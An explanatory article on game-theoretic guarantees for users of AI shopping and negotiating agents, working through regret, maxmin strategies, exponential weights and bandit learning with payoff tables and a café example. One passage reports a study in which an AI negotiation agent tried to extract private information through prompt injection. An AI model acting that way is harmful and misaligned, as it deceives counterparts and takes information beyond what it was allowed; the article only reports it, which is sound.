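# What one user can be promised when their AI agent faces adversarial or learning opponents

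## What is a welfare guarantee for one user of an AI agent?

A welfare guarantee for the user of an AI agent is a promise about that person's gains and losses that holds whatever the other parties do. The agent is software that chooses actions for the user, such as buying, bidding, negotiating or playing a game. The other parties may be careless, hostile, selfish or still learning, and the user usually can't find out which. The mathematics behind such guarantees comes from game theory and from online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions in an unknown environment. This mathematics is much older than the software. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, trace proposals for evaluating learning rules back to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s.

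Shopping agents already make real purchases, though not yet very well. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that when Visa had 22 agents try to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance in autumn 2026, only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. In November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Such a limit caps how much the user can lose, but an agent can still overpay every day without exceeding it.

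### The daily purchase

Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders one crate of coffee every morning. Each crate is worth $100 to the owner. A seller's pricing agent sets the day's price at either $60 or $90, and nobody at the café knows that agent's goal or how it chooses the price. Before it sees the price, the purchasing agent must commit to buying either from this seller or from a catalogue supplier who always charges $80 for the same crate. The seller's own cost is $40 a crate.

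This is a game in the technical sense because each side has a set of actions, and every combination of actions gives each side a payoff. The user's payoff is the value of the crate minus its price, and the seller's payoff is its profit. The table lists payoffs in dollars, with the user's first.

| | Seller charges $60 | Seller charges $90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Order from the seller** | 40, 20 | 10, 50 |
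| **Order from the catalogue** | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |

Real trades are more complicated, mainly because the two agents may disagree about what the goods are worth. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a buyer and a seller who both use software agents. Each agent has its own evidence about the good's value and its own limits, such as a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus. Even when both agents apply the same rule for splitting the gains equally, they can fail to trade because each applies it to a different estimate. An agent may also misjudge what its own user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A guarantee protects the payoffs that the agent works with, so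 if those misstate what the user wants, the guarantee may hold without protecting the user's actual interests.

A player can use a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability and has a payoff equal to the expected value. If the purchasing agent tosses a fair coin between seller and catalogue, the user expects $30 on a cheap day and $15 on an expensive one. Randomizing matters against anyone who can predict the agent. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that an adversary facing a deterministic learning rule can work out the rule's next action and give exactly that action a payoff of zero.

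Since the café needs coffee every day, the two agents are in a repeated game. They play the same table (the stage game) each day, and each can respond to what has happened so far. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy for the whole repeated game as a rule that gives a probability for each next action after every possible history of play. Each day in the coffee game has four possible outcomes, so after ten days a strategy must cover 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, which is more than any buyer or seller reasons through.

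The usual measure of success in a repeated game is the average payoff, the total divided by the number of rounds. Over a long enough run, even a hundred terrible days barely change this average. Economists often use a discounted sum instead, which gives early losses more weight. Most guarantees in this field concern expected averages over many rounds, so they offer a lot to a café that orders every morning for years but little to somebody buying a house.

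A Nash equilibrium, game theory's best-known idea, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. In the coffee game, it is an equilibrium for the agent to order from the catalogue and the seller to charge $90, because the agent would lose $10 by switching and the seller sells nothing at either price. But an equilibrium is not a welfare guarantee, because a player's equilibrium strategy is only sure to be a good choice if the others play theirs. In Stag Hunt, an example from Liu and colleagues, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and each gets 1.0. A player who hunts stag alone, however, gets only 0.1, while one who hunts hare always gets at least 0.5. Finding an equilibrium can also be impractical, since under standard assumptions no algorithm can do it for every two-player game in a reasonable time.

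Even when the equilibrium strategy is safe, it may not earn much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each shape with probability one third, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Shoham and colleagues point out that tournament winners never play this way. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto said that he read his competitors' minds.

### A floor, a benchmark and a cap

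The simplest promise to a user is a floor, a lower bound on the average payoff that holds whatever the others do. The café can guarantee itself $20 a day by always using the catalogue. It can't guarantee more, because if a seller charges $90 every day, any agent that keeps going back to that seller averages less than $20. The highest floor a player can secure is called the player's security level, so the café's security level is $20 a day.

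A floor may be well below what the agent could have earned. If the seller charges $60 every day, the catalogue agent still earns $20 a day when it could have earned $40. Regret measures this shortfall as the extra amount that the best single action, repeated every round, would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Suppose that over 90 days the seller charges $60 on 60 days and $90 on the other 30. Always ordering from the seller would have earned $2,700, or $30 a day, so an agent that averaged $24 has a regret of $6 a day. A no-regret agent is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, against any opponent. Regret in this standard form holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it does not account for the different prices the seller might have charged if it had noticed that the café always ordered from it.

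The remaining kind of promise, a cap on steering, limits what the opponent can gain by steering the agent. For example, a seller might charge $60 until the agent has learned to order, then $90 until it has learned to stop. Under the cap, this earns the seller no more than it could have earned with one fixed mixture of prices. In the coffee game, that limit is a profit of about $40 a day. The seller can average close to that by charging $60 at random on slightly more than a third of days, because the agent then does best to order from it.

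Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call an algorithm non-manipulable when the opponent can always do as well with an unchanging strategy as with any other. Their example is an online marketplace whose owner has more data than any of the merchants, and whose sources of profit the merchants may not fully know. If the owner has nothing to gain from an elaborate scheme, the merchants do not have to anticipate one. This simplicity is valuable, but it does not itself increase the user's payoff.

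An agent with low regret also has a floor, at least in the long run. The best fixed action against any record of prices earns at least the security level, so an agent that nearly matches that action cannot fall far below the floor. The converse is false, as the catalogue agent shows. Low regret also does not guarantee a cap on steering. Hartline describes a result by Mark Braverman and colleagues in which a seller extracts the entire surplus of a buyer running a common type of no-regret algorithm. Because the buyer can always decline, its floor is zero, so it can end with no surplus even though it has low regret and stays at its floor.

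A cap on steering is worth even less on its own. If an agent orders from the seller every morning and never looks at its records, the seller cannot steer it, because nothing the seller does changes the agent's behaviour. The seller can therefore charge $90 for ever, leaving the user with $10 a day, half of what the catalogue would have secured. The cap is valuable when combined with low regret. For games with one learner and one opponent, Collina and colleagues note that the algorithms with both properties are exactly those with no swap regret, a stricter standard that compares each action, across all the times the agent used it, with the best substitute.

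### Who might be on the other side

The easiest opponent is a fixed one, which draws its price from the same distribution every day regardless of what the agent does. Against such a seller, the agent can choose whichever action has the best record so far. This rule is called Follow the Leader, and Hartline notes that it is optimal when payoffs come independently from one unchanging distribution.

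A hostile opponent wants the user to do badly. Follow the Leader collapses against it. In Hartline's counterexample, with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule earns nothing at all, while either action, held throughout, would have earned about half a point per round. Few sellers bear their customers any malice, of course. The hostile opponent is mainly a device for proving things: a promise that survives it also survives everybody who is merely indifferent, confused or greedy. (Where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, greed and hostility come to the same thing anyway.)

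In commerce, an agent is more likely to face a self-interested opponent that plans ahead, which researchers call an optimizer. It designs its whole course of play around the agent's algorithm to maximize its own payoff, so it may treat the user well for months if that sets up a larger gain later.

When an opponent is learning, the agent's actions affect how the opponent plays later. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the row player chooses Up or Down, and Down scores one point more whatever the column player does. But an attentive column player will learn to answer Down with Left, which gives the row player 2 points. If the row player persists with Up, the column player learns to answer with Right, which gives the row player 3. Up is therefore better over repeated rounds, even though it looks worse in each one.

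Optimizers and learners are both adaptive opponents, meaning that their later actions depend on what the agent did earlier. A hostile opponent can be adaptive too. The categories overlap, and a record of play is often not enough to tell them apart. A seller that charges $60 for thirty days in a row might have a permanently low price, might be a learner that has not yet experimented with $90, or might be a planner waiting for the café to close its catalogue account. The seller could also replace its software overnight. The guarantee should therefore not depend on identifying the opponent's type. If it did, a planner would have every reason to imitate a harmless opponent.

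A guess about the opponent may still raise the user's payoff. Shoham and colleagues propose a standard that requires a nearly optimal payoff against a chosen class of likely opponents and roughly the security level against everyone else. AI companies face a less formal version of the same question. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report, Anthropic has been considering how wary its agents should be of AI counterparts in a negotiation, and wants them sceptical but not excessively suspicious. Guaranteeing the user roughly the security level would limit the harm when an agent misjudges a counterpart.

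The guarantee holds "whatever the others do" only within the game as modelled. The same article describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, which means planting text meant to hijack the other agent's instructions. The table in the coffee example has no column for that move, so a theorem about the table offers no protection against it.

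### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the coffee game the user and the seller both do better when the agent orders at $60 than when it retreats to the catalogue, so protecting the user and trading to mutual advantage can pull apart. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game for studying that tension. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Between a buyer and a seller, cooperating might mean paying promptly on one side and shipping good stock on the other. Liu and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

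| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| **Defect** | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If the user's agent is the row player, the user gets 0.6 a round when both players cooperate and 0.2 when both defect. The user gets 1.0 when their agent defects against a cooperator and 0 when it cooperates with a defector.

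## How much can a player secure without relying on anyone else?

In the coffee game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single action gives the highest guaranteed payoff. The catalogue secures $20 a day, and defecting secures 0.2 a round. In many other games, an agent can secure more by randomizing. The next table gives only the user's payoffs, because the opponent's don't affect the calculation.

| | Left | Right |
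|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

Top may earn nothing, while Bottom always earns at least 1, so the best single action secures 1. If the agent instead plays Top with probability p, the user expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2 − 2p against Right. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at p = 1/4, where both are 1.5, which is the user's security level.

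That figure is an expectation. An agent that always plays Bottom earns at least 1 in every round, while the mixture earns nothing in a quarter of the rounds in which the opponent plays Right. The standard deviation of the mixture's payoff is about 0.87 in one round against either column, but only about 0.09 for the average of 100 rounds. The expectation holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as it can't see the agent's draw before it moves. It also holds against an opponent that adapts, because the agent makes a new independent draw each round and its past actions carry no information about the next one.

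### The linear program

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes it as a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let yᵢ be the probability of the agent's action i, and let aᵢⱼ be the user's payoff when the opponent answers with action j. The program is then:

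maximize u, subject to Σᵢ yᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ u for every j, with Σᵢ yᵢ = 1 and every yᵢ ≥ 0.

The program has one constraint for each action the opponent might take, requiring the mixture to earn at least u against that action. The largest possible u is the security level, or maxmin value, and a mixture that achieves it is a maxmin strategy. Computers solve linear programs like this quickly, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium can be impractical and also requires the opponent's payoffs. To compute a maxmin strategy, the agent needs the user's payoffs and a complete list of the opponent's actions, although in a repeated game it can also reach the security level by learning.

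### The minimax theorem

Suppose that the opponent in the table wants to keep the user's payoff as low as possible. If it tosses a fair coin between Left and Right, the user expects 1.5 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom. So the user can secure 1.5, and the opponent can prevent the user from getting more. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that these two limits coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

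max over y of min over x of the user's payoff = min over x of max over y of the user's payoff,

where y is the agent's mixed strategy and x the opponent's. On the left the agent commits first and the opponent responds, and on the right the order is reversed. Without randomization the order matters. In the table, the agent's best single action secures 1, but the opponent's best single action, Right, only holds the user down to 2. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that some games would keep such a gap even with mixed strategies.

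Von Stengel derives the theorem from linear programming. The opponent's problem is the dual of the agent's, a second linear program with one variable for each of the agent's constraints. Both programs always have feasible solutions, so by the duality theorem their optimal values are equal. In the example, the dual solution is the fair coin, which gives each of the agent's two constraints a weight of one half. Adding the weighted constraints yields u ≤ 1.5, which proves that no mixture can secure more.

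In a zero-sum game, the security level is both the least the user can be guaranteed and the most the user can expect against a competent opponent. The agent gives up nothing by playing safe unless the opponent is weak, in which case it may be able to earn more by playing differently.

### Opponents who would hurt themselves

In other games, the same program still computes the security level as if the opponent wanted to minimize the player's payoff, whatever the opponent actually wants. In any equilibrium, the player's payoff is at least the security level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) prove this in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. The player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the other player does, so it does at least as well as the maxmin strategy would, and the maxmin strategy guarantees at least the security level against any opponent.

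Players can gain far more from trade or cooperation than they can secure alone. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) gives an example in which both players face the same choices. The table lists only the user's payoffs. The opponent's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped, so when the agent plays Top, the opponent gets 100 from Left, 105 from Center and nothing from Right.

| | Left | Center | Right |
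|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 210 | 5 |

Every row contains a zero, so no single action secures anything. The best mixture plays Bottom 21 times in 22 and Middle otherwise, and secures about 4.8. Yet if the agent plays Top, the user gets 100 unless the opponent chooses Right, which would cost the opponent at least 100 as well. Ismail argues that a cautious player could reasonably rule out such self-destructive moves and agree to play Top and Left. The opponent might then cheat by switching to Center for an extra 5, but the user would still get 100. (The game's only equilibrium, Bottom and Right, pays each player 5, so equilibrium reasoning hardly improves on the floor here.)

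### Several opponents

With several opponents, the linear program needs a constraint for every combination of their actions, so three opponents with ten actions each require 1,000 constraints. The floor means the same as before, but the opponents may not be able to push the user's payoff down to it.

*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) uses a small example in a proof. The agent and two opponents each choose heads or tails. The user gets 0 if both opponents match the agent's choice, and 1 otherwise. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the opponents' choices can both match only one of its two sides, so the user gets at least 1/2 on average.

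If the opponents secretly share a coin and both copy what it shows, they both match the agent half the time whatever it does, and the user gets only 1/2. If each tosses a separate coin, they both match the agent only a quarter of the time, and the user gets 3/4. The opponents can't improve on this with other independent probabilities. If they choose heads with probabilities p and q, the user loses with probability pq when the agent chooses heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) when it chooses tails. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4, and an agent that knows p and q can choose that side.

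The minmax value is the lowest payoff that opponents can impose on a player who responds optimally to their mixed strategies. With two players it equals the maxmin value, but in the heads-or-tails game it is 3/4 for independent opponents, while the maxmin value is 1/2. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) proved in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that when each of n players has m actions, sharing a coin can multiply the expected payoff of a team of n − 1 players against the remaining one by up to mⁿ⁻². In the heads-or-tails game it doubles the opponents' success rate from 1/4 to 1/2, the maximum gain for a game of that size. If every player had ten actions, three opponents could gain up to a factor of 100.

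The opponents must keep their shared coin secret from the agent, because an agent that saw it would choose the other side and never lose. But they may not need to arrange a coin in advance. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) extends work by Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala on repeated games in which a team faces a player who sees only imperfect signals of the team's moves. The teammates can use earlier moves that they remember and the player missed as their shared coin. Two pricing agents from the same vendor might instead share a random seed.

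Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, define the security value against opponents who can coordinate. This seems right for a promise to a user, since the agent usually can't check that its opponents are independent. It is also easier to compute. A linear program still gives the maxmin value, whereas Hansen and colleagues show that even approximating the minmax value closely is NP-hard with three players, so no fast general method is likely to exist.

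### Should an agent play its maxmin strategy?

Adding suitable payoffs for the opponent to the first table gives a game that John Harsanyi discussed in 1964:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe the game's only equilibrium, in which the agent plays Top four times in five and the opponent chooses each column with equal probability. The user expects 1.5, which is the security level. But if the opponent always plays Right, the equilibrium strategy earns the user only 0.4. The opponent loses nothing by switching to Right, since it expects 1.6 from either column. The maxmin strategy, which plays Top one time in four, earns the user 1.5 whether the opponent mixes equally or always plays Right.

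Harsanyi concluded that rational players should use their maxmin strategies in games where those strategies guarantee as much as the players expect to get in equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a similar game in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). That paper is mostly about sequential zero-sum games, where they cast doubt on the standard minimax advice. For games like Harsanyi's, they did not know what to recommend but leaned towards maxmin. Aumann was firmer in 1985, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

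The maxmin strategy is unstable. An opponent who expects the agent to use it will always play Left, which earns the opponent 3.25 a round rather than 0.5, and the agent could then earn 3 by switching to Top. But the opponent could respond to the switch by playing Right, which would leave the agent with 0. An agent that stays with maxmin gives up the chance of 3 to avoid the risk of 0, and it still earns as much as it would in equilibrium.

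Moshe Tennenholtz turned this observation into a design method for software agents. In *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2002), he proves that the user's security level equals the equilibrium payoff in every two-by-two game without ties or dominated actions, provided that the safest strategy mixes both actions. If the user's payoffs are a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, both values are (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d), which is 6/4 in Harsanyi's game. They are equal because the opponent's equilibrium mixture must leave the agent indifferent between its two rows, and an enemy trying to minimize the user's payoff would use the same mixture. When the safest strategy is a single action, the equality can fail. With rows (100, 40) and (60, 50), Tennenholtz chooses opponent payoffs for which the only equilibrium gives the user 52, while the second row secures 50.

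For larger games, he asks what fraction of the equilibrium payoff an agent can secure. A strategy is C-competitive if it guarantees at least 1/C of the lowest equilibrium payoff as the number of players grows. In his main example, many users each send a message over one of two lines, and the value of a line is its speed divided by the number of messages on it. If the slower line has a fraction α of the faster one's speed, the agent picks the faster line with probability α/(1 + α). Crowding one line empties the other, so the worst the other users can do is split evenly. The equilibrium payoff is then (1 + α)²/4α times what the agent secures. This ratio is at most 9/8 when α is at least one half, so the agent secures at least eight ninths of the equilibrium payoff. For arbitrary speeds, it can secure three quarters.

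His auction result is weaker. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder can secure half of its equilibrium payoff against one rival, and that share falls towards 1/e (about 37%) as the number of rivals grows. This assumes that the rivals' valuations come from a known distribution and that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. If rivals are willing to overbid without limit, the bidder can't guarantee any profit.

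Maxmin also has an advantage when a game has several equilibria, because the players may aim for different ones. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with two equilibria, which give the players (4, 2) and (3, 5). If the players aim for different equilibria, both get nothing. If each picks between the two at random, each averages 1.75, less than the 2 that either could have secured. In another of their games, two maxmin players get 6.125 each, more than the 5.75 they would each get in the only equilibrium.

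The case against maxmin is that adding an irrelevant option to a game can ruin its guarantee. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, starts from a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which tossing a coin between two actions secures 3, the same as the equilibrium payoff. He then gives each player a third action called "trick". A player who chooses it always gets 0, and the other player gets slightly less than 0, or exactly 0 if both choose it. The old equilibrium survives, since neither player would give up a positive payoff to play the trick. But the security level drops from 3 to 0, and the agent's maxmin strategy is now to play the trick. The agent would be giving up 3 a round to guard against an opponent who would have to give up 7 to hurt it. Real opponents nearly always have such an option, even if it is only refusing to do business, so this objection seems to me decisive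 against maxmin as a general rule of play.

A large share of the equilibrium payoff can still be a poor result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects secures the whole equilibrium payoff of 0.2, which is a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes a fixed probability that its opponent is trying to hurt the user rather than pursuing its own interest. He illustrates it with Chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who swerves loses 1 if the other goes straight, a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, and both lose 10 if neither swerves. Always swerving is the maxmin strategy and guarantees at least −1. The mixed equilibrium strategy swerves 90% of the time and averages −1.9 against a driver who never swerves. Under Ganzfried's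 rule, the agent can play the equilibrium mixture if the probability of malice is at most 10%, and should always swerve if it is higher. Unlike the maxmin strategy, this rule requires an estimate of how likely malice is.

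## What does a no-regret agent promise, and how does it keep the promise?

A maxmin strategy protects the user without learning anything from the record of play. A no-regret agent does learn from it, and still has a guarantee. Let uᵢ(a) be what action a would have earned the user in round i, given what the opponent did in that round, and let aᵢ be the action that the agent took. Its external regret per round after n rounds is

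(1/n) × [maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ)].

An algorithm has no regret if the expected value of this quantity shrinks to zero, or falls below it, against every opponent. James Hannan introduced the idea in 1957, and economists still call such algorithms Hannan-consistent. Policy regret, the subject of *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

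For now, suppose the agent finds out after each round what every action would have earned. The café's agent can do this if it looks up the seller's price even on days when it orders from the catalogue.

### Why following the record fails

Follow the Leader, which picks the action with the best total so far, can leave the café worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose the seller knows the rule. On the first day the totals are level and the agent uses the catalogue, so the seller charges $60. Ordering from the seller would have earned $40, compared with $20 from the catalogue, so the agent switches to the seller. The seller then charges $90 for two days, which brings both totals to $60, and the agent goes back to the catalogue. Repeating this cycle earns the user $40 every three days, or $13.33 a day, while keeping to either action would have earned $20 a day. The regret stays at $6.67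 a day for as long as the cycle repeats, and the user earns less than the security level.

An opponent can defeat any deterministic rule by predicting the agent's action each round, then giving that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The agent earns nothing over n rounds. At least one of its k actions was used in at most n/k rounds, so playing that action every time would have earned at least n − n/k. The regret per round is therefore at least 1 − 1/k, which is at least one half whenever the agent has two or more actions.

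The agent has to randomize. One way is to add a random head start to each action's total payoff so far, then play the action with the highest result. An opponent who knows the true totals still doesn't know which action that will be. Hartline notes that the agent should draw new head starts every round if the opponent reacts to earlier play.

### Exponential weights

The best-known no-regret algorithm replaces the leader with a gradual preference for actions that have done well. It works as follows, with payoffs between 0 and h and a learning rate ε between 0 and 1:

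1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of each action by (1 + ε) raised to the power of its payoff divided by h.

With ε = 1 and h = 1, a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged. Here is a run of four rounds with two actions, A and B, which reproduces an example of Hartline's:

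| Round | Weights of A and B | Probability of A | Payoffs of A and B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | 0, 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | 0, 1 | 0.33 |

The agent expects 1.7 points in total. Either action alone would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3 points, or 0.075 a round.

The proof that regret vanishes follows the total weight. If x is between 0 and 1, then (1 + ε)ˣ is at most 1 + εx. So in a round where the agent's expected payoff is e, the total weight grows by a factor of at most 1 + εe/h, which is at most exp(εe/h). The total weight starts at k. After n rounds it is at most k·exp(εE/h), where E is the agent's total expected payoff. It is also at least the weight of the best action, which is (1 + ε) to the power B/h if that action's payoffs add up to B. Taking logarithms gives

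(B/h) ln(1 + ε) ≤ ln k + εE/h.

In other words, the best action can't have done very well unless the agent did well too. Since ln(1 + ε) is at least ε − ε², rearranging gives E ≥ (1 − ε)B − (h/ε) ln k. And since B is at most hn, the total regret is at most εhn + (h/ε) ln k. A high learning rate increases the first term and a low one increases the second. They are equal when ε = √(ln k / n), and the regret per round is then at most

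2h√(ln k / n).

This argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves, as long as the opponent cannot see the agent's random draw before moving. The bound therefore applies to adaptive opponents too.

### How long the promise takes to mean something

For an agent with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on regret is about 0.30 a round after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. Since 0.30 is nearly a third of the payoff range, the promise means little over a small number of rounds. Software that bids in thousands of advertising auctions a day could reach 10,000 rounds within a week, but a café that orders once a day would need 27 years.

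A tighter analysis with a better-chosen learning rate lowers the bound on regret from 0.30 to about 0.11 per round, and no algorithm can lower it much further. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the ten actions earns 0 or 1 point each round. Every agent then averages 50 points over 100 rounds, while the luckiest action averages about 58. So no agent can guarantee a regret below about 0.08 per round over 100 rounds.

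The café has only two actions, which lowers the bound on regret. Its payoffs run from $10 to $40, so subtracting $10 from each makes h equal to 30. Over one year, the regret is at most 60√(ln 2 / 365), or $2.61 a day. The user can therefore expect at least $17.39 a day against the seller who exploited Follow the Leader, up from $13.33, and at least $37.39 a day against a seller who always charges $60. The catalogue would have secured $20 a day in both cases, so the user accepts a small risk in the first year for the chance of nearly doubling the payoff.

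### From low regret to a floor

The long-run floor follows from the user's security level, v, which is the payoff the maxmin strategy guarantees in expectation in every round, whatever the opponent does. Over n rounds against the opponent's actual moves, that strategy would have had an expected total of at least nv. This total is a weighted average of what the single actions would have earned, so at least one of them would have earned nv or more. The agent's average payoff is therefore at least v minus its regret per round.

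In the first table of the previous section, where Top gives 3 or 0 and Bottom gives 1 or 2, the security level is 1.5. If the opponent has played Left in a fraction q of the rounds, always playing Top would have averaged 3q, and always playing Bottom 2 − q. The larger of these is at least 1.5 for every q, and exactly 1.5 when q is one half. After 10,000 rounds the bound on regret is 0.05 a round, so the user can expect at least 1.45 a round. If the opponent played Left 80% of the time, the user can expect at least 2.35, while the maxmin strategy would still have averaged 1.5.

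The agent never uses the opponent's payoffs, and it doesn't need a list of the opponent's actions or a linear program. The promise holds for any number of opponents, even if they coordinate using shared random signals that the agent can't see, because the proof treats everything outside the agent as a single opponent.

The guarantee is weaker than the maxmin strategy's in one respect. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in symmetric zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a maxmin player expects at least to break even. Over n rounds, a no-regret player may lose a total on the order of √n, and in some games it does lose that much. As the rounds continue, the average loss per round shrinks, but the possible total loss grows. With ten actions, the bound on total regret is 30 points after 100 rounds and 303 after 10,000. That may matter to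 a user with a small budget.

### Approachability

A year before Hannan's paper, Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked whether a player whose payoffs are lists of numbers, such as money and delivery time, can bring the average list into a chosen convex set whatever the opponent does. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an example in which the player picks x, the opponent picks y, and the player wants them to be equal. No fixed x matches every y, but over many rounds the player can correct for past gaps until the averages agree. Blackwell proved that a player can approach any closed convex set if, for each mixture of moves the opponent might use, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. His strategy finds the point of the set nearest to the current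 average and draws a boundary through that point, perpendicular to the line joining it to the average. The player then picks a mixture whose expected payoff is on the set's side of the boundary against every possible move, which moves the average toward the set.

To apply this to regret, we list the agent's regret for each of its actions and let the target be all lists with no positive entry. A player who knew the opponent's mixture could play a best response and have no positive regret, so the target is approachable. The resulting algorithm, which Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) call regret matching in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. An agent whose regrets for three actions are 3, 1 and −2 would play them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan proved the converse,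 that a no-regret algorithm for linear losses can solve any approachability problem.

### When the agent sees only its own payoff

Often the agent learns only what its chosen action earned. If the seller reveals its price only to customers who order, a café that uses the catalogue doesn't learn the seller's price that day. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

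The agent can still use exponential weights if it estimates the missing payoffs. It divides the payoff it received by the probability of choosing that action, and records 0 for all the others. If the café's agent orders from the seller with probability 0.1 and earns $40, it records $400. On the nine days in ten when it uses the catalogue, it records 0 for the seller, so the estimate is right on average. But the estimates vary widely, and an action with a tiny probability could produce an enormous estimate. The agent therefore has to try every action now and then, including those that look bad.

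The main drawback is the time it takes. For an algorithm of this kind called Exp3, Hartline reports a bound of 2.63h√(k ln k / n), which has an extra factor of k under the root. With ten actions, the bound exceeds 1 after 100 rounds and so guarantees nothing. It falls to 0.13 a round after 10,000 rounds and to 0.03 after about 173,000.

Total regret of the order of √n is unavoidable here even in simple games, but the user may accept a lower target than the best action in hindsight. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, measure the shortfall from what the safest single action guarantees. In the table with Top and Bottom, that is 1 a round rather than 1.5. An agent whose average approaches 1.5 gains about half a point a round on this lower target, and that gain eventually outweighs regret that grows only like √n. Their proof implies that, with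 an algorithm called Tsallis-INF, the expected total shortfall in this game is at most 147 points, however long play lasts. In games where the safest single action is also a strict equilibrium action, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Both results hold against any adaptive opponent.

### When every player has no regret

So far, only the user's agent has needed to follow a no-regret algorithm. If all the players follow one, the frequencies of their combinations of actions form a coarse correlated equilibrium in the limit. This is a distribution over combinations in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result follows directly because the equilibrium condition for each player is the same inequality as having no regret.

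The players' actions can be correlated even if nobody arranged it. In Chicken, two drivers who take turns swerving each average 0. Against the same moves by the other driver, always swerving would have averaged −0.5 and always going straight −4.5, so neither driver has any regret. Only the record of play has to settle down, and the players may keep changing their actions from round to round.

These patterns are much easier to reach than a Nash equilibrium, but they aren't always good for the user. Suppose the café and the seller in the coffee game both run no-regret algorithms, and that the café buys at $60 on a fraction s of days. Had the seller always charged $90, its profit would have been higher by $30s a day on average, so s must shrink to zero. The café's remaining orders are then nearly all at $90, where the catalogue is better, so these disappear as well. In the long run the café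 always uses the catalogue. The user gets $20 a day and the seller gets nothing, although trading at $60 would have given them $40 and $20. (If the players have no swap regret, the pattern is a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition, but it leads to the same place here.)

### Games with changing states

In a negotiation, each offer changes what the parties can do next. A Markov game models this with a state that depends on everyone's earlier actions. Play consists of K episodes of H steps each, and a policy gives the agent's action probabilities in every state. One natural benchmark is the minimax value, which is the security level for a whole episode. The other is the best single policy in hindsight, which corresponds to external regret.

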